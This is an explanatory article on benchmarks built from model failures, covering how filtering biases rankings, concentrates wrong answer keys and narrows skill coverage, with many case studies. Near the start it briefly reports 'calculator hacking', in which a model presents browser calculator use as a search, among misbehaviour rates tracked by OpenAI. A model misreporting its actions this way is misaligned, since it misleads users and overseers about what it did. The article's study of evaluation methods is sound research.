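Williams and colleagues also tried to correct the results from the challenging prompts by calibration. They fitted a line relating test results to real error rates for earlier GPT-5 models, then used it to predict the rates for GPT-5.4. Estimates from replayed conversations were closer to the real rates than these predictions in six of nine categories, including all four where the rate had changed substantially.

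Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked, the replay method's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, mainly because many of the rates had hardly changed. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

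For that reason, the GPT-5.6 card compares one simulation with another. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer replayed conversations, so that any fault in the simulation would affect them about equally. (Re-running the filter model serves much the same purpose.) The forecast rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% of responses to 0.07%, although the score for the same category on the Production Benchmarks improved slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%.

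That is a milder version of the example with 10,000 prompts, although it isn't conclusive. The 0.4-point improvement is probably noise. OpenAI also tested many categories for changes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two changes may have looked significant by chance. The difference in scale is much clearer, since GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 5.2% of the benchmark conversations, about 75 times the rate forecast for ordinary conversations, most of which have nothing to do with sex.

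Researchers outside a company can do something similar with public data. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. An outside builder could use such a collection as the unselected control set for a safety test built from a model's failures.

A random sample is of little use for very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, but a developer would still want to find it if it helped someone build a weapon. To find such failures, developers still need prompts chosen because they are likely to make a model fail.

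## Whether the filter changes the ranking of models

In theory, a failure filter should lower the filter model's score by a few points relative to an equally good rival's. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't affect someone who mainly wants to know which model is better, but this relative loss could if it happens often enough in practice to change rankings.

The main controlled experiment is in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers filtered the same test sets with 18 different models and compared the resulting rankings. These models are now very old. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one to pick an answer from a short list, whereas current models write their own.

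### How AFLite filters a test

They used AFLite, an algorithm that looks for examples whose answers are hard to predict from a model's internal representation of the text. It works as follows:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the task's training examples. Then use it to turn every training and test example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Take a random part of the training examples and train a simple classifier to predict the right answers from the embeddings. Do this 64 times, with a new random part each time.
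3. For each example, calculate the share of classifiers that predict the right answer, leaving out any that trained on that example.
4. Remove the test examples that at least 75% of the classifiers got right. Remove the most predictable training examples too, up to a fixed number per round.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, until few easy training examples remain or the training set reaches a minimum size.

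The original AFLite filtered a whole dataset before it was split into training and test examples. Phang and colleagues wanted to study the effect on tests alone, so they never trained the classifiers on test examples. They also set no limit on how many test examples could be removed in one round. In most cases, the first round removed more than half.

### Eighteen filters and four datasets

The 18 models came from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Each served as the filter in turn, and the researchers tested all 18 on every filtered set. They trained the models used for testing separately from the filters, so a model tested on its "own" set shared with the filter only the general-purpose model from which both had started.

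In two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to classify whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, filtered it. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest this is because weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, so a weak filter keeps the examples that break those rules, while a strong one solves and removes them.

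The ranking of the models also depended on the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters changed it greatly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to score higher, but the exact order varied with the filter. This was true even when the researchers excluded models that shared a base with the filter.

No model rose in rank when its own base model was the filter. All of them dropped several places except the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom.

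However, a model can fall several places with only a small change in score. On the full MNLI test, the seven best models were within 1.7 points of each other, so a slight disadvantage could move one of them from first to seventh. On Cosmos QA, the top seven were spread over 13 points, which probably helps explain why their order changed less.

### Bias or noise

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. The filtered sets may be biased, because a set that targets one model can be unfairly hard for some models but not others. Or the rankings may be mostly noise. If a strong filter leaves only questions that nobody can answer reliably, every model is close to guessing, and the order depends on luck. On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between roughly 35% and 45% under the strongest filters.

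If eighteen models were spread evenly over ten points, neighboring models would be about 0.6 points apart, and noise could easily reorder them. If a filtered set had 1,000 examples and the models' mistakes were unrelated, the difference between two models scoring near 40% would have a standard error of about two points.

But noise can't explain why models did worse on sets filtered with their own base. If luck alone decided the order, some models in the lower half of the ranking would have moved up, and none did. So there was a real penalty for the filter model, as well as a lot of noise that affected everyone. (The filters also favored examples on which human annotators disagreed, which would add to the noise.)

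Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two datasets whose writers had worked against a live model. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs in three rounds, against BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. On the later rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance, so the examples were leading it to wrong answers. The researchers tested a different copy of RoBERTa-Large from the one the writers had attacked, which suggests that the weakness came from the base model both copies shared.

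Results were broadly similar on AdversarialQA, a set of questions about short passages. Stronger filter models produced questions that were harder for all models, with signs that they were harder still for the filter model itself. Only two of the 18 models had served as filters for either dataset, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this part of the study. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model's own score to measure how hard a set is.

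It isn't clear how far this applies to current models. AFLite removes an example only if most of the 64 classifiers get it right, whereas many current benchmark builders decide based on one or a few written answers. Current models may also share more of their weaknesses with each other, which would make the penalty smaller.

### A narrow lead and a narrow defeat

OpenAI explicitly warned about this penalty when it published two of its benchmarks. The first is IndQA, which has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages. According to *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI tried each question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5, and kept it only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer. OpenAI warns that this makes it harder to compare GPT-5 with rival models, and "could disadvantage all OpenAI models".

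GPT-5 still came first with 34.9%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 34.3%, according to the exam-preparation site Adda247. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 29.7%, Grok 4 28.5%, o3 28.1% and GPT-4o 20.3%.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the second benchmark, also called FrontierScience. For the Olympiad part, the company recruited 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads, who wrote more than 500 questions, of which OpenAI released 100. If one of OpenAI's internal models solved a draft question, the writer had to change it. OpenAI says in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) that it expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models". Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%.

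A lead is stronger evidence when the filter works against the leading model than when there is no filter. Suppose the filter lowers the score of OpenAI's model by zero to five points relative to Google's. If OpenAI's model is one point ahead on the filtered test, it would be one to six points ahead on equally hard questions chosen without regard to either model.

A narrow defeat is almost no evidence of which model is better. If OpenAI's model scored one point behind, its true position could be anywhere from one point behind to four points ahead. On IndQA, o3 finished 1.6 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash, too small a gap to determine which model is more accurate on questions about India. Reka Core's fall from third to eighth on Vibe-Eval is hard to interpret for the same reason.

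This reasoning only works if the lead isn't due to chance and nothing else in the test favors the builder's model. Neither condition clearly holds for FrontierScience. OpenAI averaged each model's score over 20 attempts at every question, which removes most of the luck in individual answers. But with only 100 questions, the luck of which ones were included could still move each score by about four points. Even with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues could only place the two joint leaders between first and sixth, using 80% intervals.

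OpenAI also ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, which lets it think for longer, and the other reasoning models at "high". Extra effort raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.5% to 77.1% over the range of settings that Wang and colleagues tested. GPT-5 graded the answers, but that probably matters little when it only has to compare a short answer with the reference. Wang and colleagues describe the two models as comparable, which is the safest reading. IndQA's 0.6-point gap is also too small to count as a lead.

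Results on unfiltered olympiad exams are close too. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested newer models on 13 sets of questions, mostly from real competitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in physics, chemistry and biology, while GPT-5.5 led on the four contests from 2026. So the leader changes with the choice of exam even when no model has filtered the questions. The older exams may have been in some models' training data, and the models tested aren't the ones in OpenAI's comparison, so the results are weak evidence about the size of FrontierScience's bias.

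OpenAI says it will use IndQA mainly to measure progress within one family of models. That avoids unfair comparisons with other companies' models, but comparisons with the older OpenAI models used to filter the questions can still be unfair. GPT-4o helped choose all the questions and GPT-5 helped choose only some, so part of the 14.6-point gap between the two models may come from the filter.

### SimpleQA's check with Claude

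SimpleQA's writers had tested their questions only on OpenAI models, so the test might have been hard only for those models. Wei and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude models on it as a "sanity check". Claude didn't score very highly either, so they concluded that the questions were probably hard for frontier models in general.

| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Correct among attempted (%) |
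|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 38.8 |

The check rules out the worst case, in which other companies' models would have answered the questions easily, but it can't show whether the filter changed the ranking. GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.3 points, but it might have won by 12 on questions chosen without regard to OpenAI's models. To find out, the builders would have needed to run both models on an unselected control set, such as a random sample of all the draft questions.

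The ranking also depends on how one counts questions a model declines to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about a third of them and GPT-4o almost none. Claude was right more often when each model was scored only on the questions it attempted.

The filter may have contributed to that difference. It kept a question only if at least one of the four OpenAI models answered incorrectly, so it would have dropped any question that all four declined to answer. This would tend to make OpenAI's models look more overconfident than Claude. The effect may be modest, because one wrong answer out of four was enough to keep a question.

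### Keeping questions that models refuse

A filter can also select for good behavior, and then it should help the models that do the filtering. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. They gave 3,350 requests to each of five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). They kept the 1,935 requests that at least two models refused, then turned these into longer conversations for the test.

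Models from the five filter families might therefore look safer than they are. To check, Liu and colleagues compared 15 such models with Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, whose developers had no part in building the test. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is safer.

| Group | Models tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside models | 3 | 6.17 |
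| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

Two filter families scored far above the outside models, one was about level and two were lower. If being in the filter gave a large advantage, all five should have benefited. Liu and colleagues think the high scores of Claude and GPT are more likely to reflect their developers' safety training. A test on the models' average scores gave a p-value of 0.30, so a difference this large would not be unusual if the filter families and outside models were alike.

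The test is weak evidence that the filter had no effect, because with only three outside models it could have missed a substantial one. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a fifth of the scale. Gemini and DeepSeek might have scored even lower without the filter.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that both filtered the requests and took the test. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36, and Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that filtering the requests doesn't give a model an advantage. But Opus is Anthropic's larger model and might have been further ahead on an unfiltered set.

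Another of their checks is better designed because it compares each model family with itself. Four models had written the test conversations, and the researchers checked whether a family scored differently on conversations written by one of its own members. After adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty, they found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on Claude's conversations than on the others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. This check measures the effect of writing the test, not of filtering it, but it shows that a model's involvement in making a test can affect scores for one family and not for another.

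### Leaving one model out of the filter

The most informative recent evidence comes from *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which includes multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. Seven open-weight models answered a pool of 2,665 questions, and the builders kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. For each of six of these models, they then repeated the selection without that model and tested the model on the resulting questions.

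| Model | Score on the whole pool (%) | Score when left out of the filter (%) | Score when in the filter (%) | Questions that only this model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 83.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron Super | 70.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 191 |

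These models scored between 0.8 and 6.0 points lower because they were in the filter. The last column, which follows from the sizes of the question sets, shows why. Adding a model to the filter adds exactly the questions that only that model got wrong. There were 191 questions that only Llama 3.3 got wrong, so it lost the most points.

The six models ranked in the same order on the filtered set as on the whole pool because the filter couldn't change their order. The builders discarded a question only if all seven models had solved it, so every model lost the same 969 correct answers.

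A model that wasn't used to build the filter is a better test of whether filtering changes the ranking. Qwen3.8-27B scored 72.0% on the whole pool, 1.9 points behind Gemma 4, and both scored 59.0% on the filtered set. Huang and colleagues take this tie as a sign that the filter preserved the ranking, but Gemma 4's lead had disappeared. Qwen had missed about 51 of the 969 discarded questions, equivalent to three points on the filtered set, so dropping them helped it relative to Gemma 4.

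A three-point change is enough to swap two closely matched models, but not to put a weak model ahead of a strong one. Some of the change may be luck. The scores fit together exactly, which suggests that they come from the same attempts that selected the questions, and the filter models would probably regain some of the lost points in a fresh run. But this filter was loose and kept 64% of the pool. A strict filter that used only one model should lower that model's score more.

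### An experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect for current frontier models, researchers would need a model from each major developer and one pool of questions with human-checked answers. They would filter the pool separately with each model, then run every model again on every filtered set. This would repeat Phang and colleagues' design with modern models and written answers.

It separates the penalty for being the filter from the general difficulty of each set. Suppose laboratory A's model scores 38% on the set it filtered itself and 46% on the set that B's model filtered. B's model scores 42% on its own set and 44% on A's. Each does worse on its own set, A's by eight points and B's by two, so the average penalty is five points. (A's set is also three points harder for both models, which raises A's figure and lowers B's by the same amount.)

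The researchers would also need to compare each filtered set with random subsets of the pool of the same size, because using fewer items changes the ranking a little regardless of the filter. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), random subsets with 476 of a benchmark's 790 items ranked 14 models slightly differently from the full set, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The researchers could attribute a change in ranking to the filter only if it were larger than the change from random subsets.

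Some findings suggest that the penalty would be small for most models. *RankLLM* (2026) examined 30 models' answers to 35,550 questions and looked for questions where one model family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighted by the strength of the models that failed. It found only 246, or 0.7%, and none were among the 1,000 hardest, which seem to be hard for all models. But a question counted only if at least two models from the family had failed it, so the figure leaves out mistakes that only one model makes. Those were common in OpenTWBench, where at least 495 of the 1,696 kept questions were missed by only one of the seven models.

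*RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations written by another model, is partly comparable. It found that bias from the choice of writer affected the model that wrote the conversations but hardly changed the ranks of the others. In the 2021 experiment, strong filters also changed the order of the other models, so with such filters a reader can't just set aside the filter model's rank and trust the rest.

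Seven models have already answered all 2,665 questions about Taiwan, so for this experiment Huang and colleagues would only need to sort those answers into seven filtered sets and run each model once more.

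## Whether the kept questions have correct answers

All of these comparisons assume the answer key is right. A filter that keeps the questions a model fails removes many questions with correct answers but hardly any with wrong ones, so wrong answers can make up a much larger share of the test than of the original pool.

### How the faulty share grows

Let e be the share of faulty questions in the candidate pool. Suppose the filter model fails a share g of the faulty questions and a share f of the sound ones. The share of faulty questions among those kept is then

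eg / (eg + (1 − e)f).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are faulty (e = 2%) and the filter model fails 19 of them (g = 95%). It might pass the other one by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key.

| Failure rate on sound questions (f) | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 19 | 4% |
| 20% | 196 | 19 | 9% |
| 5% | 49 | 19 | 28% |

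A better filter model or a stricter rule for keeping questions increases the share of faulty questions in the test, because it removes more of the sound ones. Suppose the laboratory in the chart example adds 20 faulty questions to its 1,000 sound ones, and the model fails the same 19 of them on every attempt. Those 19 stay in the test under either rule, but they make up 6% of it if the laboratory keeps questions after one failure and 11% if it requires four.

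SimpleQA provides a real example, with a person in place of the filter model. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third person, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. When the researchers read all 56, they found that the question was faulty in 28 cases, the grader had rejected a good answer in 15, and the person had made a mistake in only 13. Half the questions in a test built from those 56 would be faulty, compared with about 3% of the original 1,000.

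### Wrong, ambiguous or just hard

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect when they filtered two datasets of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI, with 18 models. Five crowdworkers had labelled each pair, and the datasets' builders had accepted a pair only if at least three agreed on its label. The stronger the filter model, the less the crowdworkers had agreed about the pairs it left in the test. They had largely agreed about the pairs each model removed in the first round.

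Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these pairs were mislabelled, ambiguous or so difficult that even careful people make mistakes. They doubt that combining several filter models would help, since all the models tended to select such pairs. They suggest collecting more labels for each pair and having models predict how people's answers split.

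A builder needs to know which explanation applies, because each calls for a different response. One question in Humanity's Last Exam described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and its answer key needed correcting because it placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another question used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the answer key uses a maximum of ten million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. That question only needs to state which maximum to use. A question that is sound but hard needs no change.

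One way to tell these cases apart is to have several experts answer independently, though this works only if they can solve the question. If the question is hard but sound, the experts who solve it will agree with the answer key. If the key is wrong, they will tend to agree with each other but not with the key. If the question is ambiguous, their answers will split.

Models' failures can also help locate wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and reviewed every question that at most one model answered correctly. Two of these had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, or depended on an image or another part of the exam. Nobody had filtered the exams by model failure, so an error rate of 2% or 3% seems realistic for an ordinary pool of questions.

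### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Several groups have audited Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept questions that a panel of leading models got wrong. The exam's reviewers had graduate degrees, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used human experts and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and published the results in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged from published research that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

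The organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one expert's disagreement was enough to count against a question. The organisers consider that rule too strict. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer, which the others had missed.

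They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and outside reviewers had not always understood this.

The point about single reviewers is a good one, but the point about unpublished experiments is a weaker defence of the benchmark. A contributor may be right, but nobody else can check, and a model that follows the published evidence is marked wrong. Both estimates are still far above SimpleQA's 3%.

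*The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a later, close review of 99 text-only physics questions that require several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, or about 16%, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. This is close to the organisers' estimate of 15.4% for the whole exam, though with a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 9% to 23%.

Such error rates can arise even when contributors are careful. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts (19%) got past the panel of models. If 15.4% of those were faulty, they would amount to only about 3% of all attempts. This estimate is rough because many attempts were probably revisions of the same question and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. Letting contributors test questions on the models as they wrote may also have added errors, because a contributor who is wrong about the answer will often beat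 the models on the first try, while one who is right may need many drafts.

### Repairing the exam

The most complete audit comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its reference solution separately. Frontier models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and confirmed 668 questions as they stood.
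2. For questions that looked fixable, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs that would not change what the question tested. Models suggested further repairs and checked the results, and in-house experts chose the final version. They repaired 1,143 questions.

The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts disagreed, lacked the right specialist knowledge or would have needed to make unusual assumptions.

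Many of the repairs changed only the reference solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the number of repairs is not the number of wrong answer keys. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues ran eight models five times on the text-only questions, before and after the repairs. The table gives the results for seven of the models, and its last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

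| Model | Original exam (%) | Corrected exam (%) | Changed questions, before (%) | Changed questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
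| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, though DeepSeek gained slightly more, and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. If the gains came only from the changed questions, those questions must make up about a quarter of the exam. For GPT-5.2, a 38-point gain on a quarter of the questions raises the overall score by about 10 points.

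The seven models ranked in the same order on both exams, but some of the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points on the original exam and by 4.9 on the corrected one.

Most of the models also do better on the repaired questions than on the rest of the corrected exam. Grok scores 43% on the repaired questions and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the rest. The original filter may explain this, because it let in sound questions that the panel found hard but could let in faulty ones however easy they were. Some of the faulty questions may therefore have been fairly easy once repaired.

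Another possible explanation is that models helped with the repairs, which may have moved some answers towards what models tend to say. The rest of the exam also includes the 689 uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong answers. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but the repairs don't appear to have favoured Qwen3-Max, whose gain of 8.2 points is typical.

The repairs also affect how overconfident models appear on the exam. Phan and colleagues had found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But some of GPT-5.2's confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct. On the changed questions, the repairs reduced its calibration error, a measure of the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, from 63% to 28%.

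### When the grader is wrong

A filter also collects grading errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out how imperfect marking affects an ordinary score. If a marker accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy t will receive a score of

st + α(1 − t).

Suppose the grader rejects 2% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model with a true accuracy of 95% then scores 93.1%, which is a small error. But out of 1,000 responses, the grader marks 69 wrong, and 19 of those are actually correct. If a builder keeps all 69 questions as failures, the model answered 28% of them correctly.

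SimpleQA's check with a third person shows that this can happen even with a good grader. The grader rejected fewer than 2% of the good answers, but those rejections made up more than a quarter of the apparent failures.

A grading error does less damage than a wrong answer key if it happens at random, because the question is still sound and the model will probably get credit for it on a re-run. But if the grader rejects a correct answer every time because of its format or units, the effect is the same as that of a wrong key. A builder can catch both kinds of error by reading the responses marked wrong, or by sending them to a second grader and reading only the ones where the graders disagree.

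### What human checking can do

SimpleQA's main safeguard, the independent second answer, came after the question writers had tried their questions on models. A builder could also collect second answers before filtering. If the check catches the same share of faulty questions either way, the order doesn't affect the final test, but checking after filtering takes much less work. In the last row of the first table, people would have to answer 1,000 questions before filtering but only 68 after it. The advantage of checking the whole pool is that it also catches faulty questions that could otherwise end up in an unselected control set.

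The check would have to catch 18 of the 19 faulty questions among those 68 to bring the faulty share back to 2%, as in the original pool. If it caught only 80% of them, about 7% of the remaining test would still be faulty.

Wei and colleagues also kept a question only if the two people had found sources on at least two websites and the second person confirmed that it had a single answer that wouldn't change over time. The remaining faults were mostly subtle. Some questions about the distance between cities didn't specify driving or flying. Reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had been on show at the same exhibition in two years, so a question about it had two correct answers. The 3% estimate also doesn't count any error that all three people shared.

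Dropping a question whenever two people disagree works well for facts that anyone can look up. For research-level questions, it would throw out many of the hardest ones, because the second expert would often be wrong. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam instead let each question's original author answer objections until the author, the auditors and the organisers agreed. This is less likely to discard difficult questions that are sound, but it takes far more time. They did it for two samples of 200 questions (an earlier version of the paper says 300), and used what they learned to look for similar faults elsewhere.

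Reviewing every kept question in this way would be better still, but it may not settle all of them. In *HLE-Verified*, specialists left more than a quarter of the exam's questions unresolved. A builder can leave such questions out of the main score and publish them separately until someone resolves them.

### Finding suspicious keys from models' answers

Reviewers can use statistical methods to decide which questions to check first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined seven benchmarks with almost 21,000 questions, using answers from 114 models. The answer key records the correct option for each multiple-choice question in some benchmarks, and the best of several responses to each prompt in others.

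On a sound question, stronger models should be more likely to match the key. If they are less likely to match it than weaker models, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel used a longer version of the formula from item response theory:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Ability (θ), difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) mean the same as before. The new term c is the chance that an extremely weak model matches the answer key, and d is the same chance for an extremely strong model. The researchers fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. They flagged the question if the curve with d set to 0 fitted the models' answers better.

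This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those analysed. GPT-5.4, which checked the keys after being shown several strong models' assessments, judged 81% of the flagged questions mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. When Land and Bikel excluded subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. One key, produced by an older automatic judge that favoured long answers, marked as better a response claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

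Other errors came from earlier benchmarks whose questions the builders had reused without checking. Filtering a pool of old benchmark questions therefore tends to concentrate the errors already in it.

A simpler method worked almost as well. When the researchers ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models gave a different answer from the key, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. The full method also needs many models. Its accuracy on the 100 most suspicious questions was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with seven. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgments, and people reviewing the top questions found that it sometimes judged a key correct when the question was subjective.

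Neither method can distinguish a question with a wrong answer key from a correctly keyed question with a tempting wrong option. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible but wrong option, the pattern of answers looks the same as it would for a mislabelled question. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the scores to decide which questions people should review, not to change keys automatically.

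In a failure-mined set, a strict filter keeps questions because strong models disagree with the answer key, which is the same pattern these methods use to flag possibly wrong keys. If every model fails a question, the curve also can't show a difference between weak and strong models. Land and Bikel set aside questions on which all general-purpose models gave the same answer, and examined the unanimous failures separately.

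A builder that saves the answers marked wrong can learn from them. If six models from different companies all give the same answer to a question with thousands of possible answers, the answer key is worth checking carefully, but if their answers all differ, the question is more likely to be hard or badly worded.

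## Whether the kept questions cover the skill or one model's weak points

Even with a perfect answer key, the kept questions may test only part of the skill the benchmark is named after. The filter discards questions its model already answers well, and those can cover most of the skill. Bowman and Dahl call this "mode-seeking" behaviour, meaning the test concentrates on a few kinds of question instead of covering them all.

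### How most of a skill can disappear

Suppose another lab has 1,000 chart prompts that test three sub-skills. Its filter model is better than the one in the earlier example and fails only 92 of the prompts.

| Sub-skill | Prompts in the pool | Filter model's failure rate | Prompts kept | Share of the pool | Share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading a single value | 600 | 2% | 12 | 60% | 13% |
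| comparing two lines | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30% | 33% |
| reading stacked bars | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 54% |

Suppose the next version fails 12% of the single-value prompts instead of 2%, but only 30% of the stacked-bar prompts instead of 50%. Assume for simplicity that all prompts within a sub-skill are equally hard. Accuracy on the whole pool falls from 91% to 87%. On the kept set, the old version would score 69% in a fresh re-run and the new one 79%. The laboratory would see a ten-point improvement in a model that has become worse at reading charts. The new version gives 60 fewer correct answers to single-value prompts in the pool, but only about one fewer in the kept set.

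The laboratory could weight the results back to 60%, 30% and 10%. But 12 prompts would then determine 60% of the score, so each wrong answer among them would lower it by five points. Those 12 would usually also be harder than the 588 single-value prompts that the filter discarded.

This matters less if other models have the same weak points. If every model reads single values well and struggles with stacked bars, a test full of stacked bars is a sensible way to compare them. But when models struggle with different things, the test mostly measures how closely each one resembles the model used to filter the questions.

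### Failures that belong to one model

*Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) extended a benchmark for social bias. Each item pairs a sentence from a real source with a generalisation about a group, such as women or Muslims. The model has to decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer is always "neither". The researchers blanked out words in the generalisations and had a BERT model suggest 20 words for each blank. They then ran three filter models on the items, counted what each got wrong, and kept an item if at least one model got it wrong.

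| Filter model | Items it got wrong | About gender | About race | About religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 9,322 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| BART | 4,751 | 49% | 11% | 41% |
| RoBERTa | 3,720 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

All three models attempted the same items. If ELECTRA had been the only filter, 28% of the items sent to reviewers would have been about race, compared with 11% if BART had been the only filter.

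Some stereotypes almost vanished. The researchers started with 288 blanked items about Black people as criminals and 170 about Asian men as feminine, but the finished benchmark's 12,860 items include only eight about the first stereotype and two about the second. The 256 blanked items about men as breadwinners grew to 2,232. Reviewers also removed items that made no sense or didn't express a stereotype, and the counts don't separate their effect from the filter's. With only eight items about Black people as criminals, a later model's score would barely change if it picked up that stereotype.

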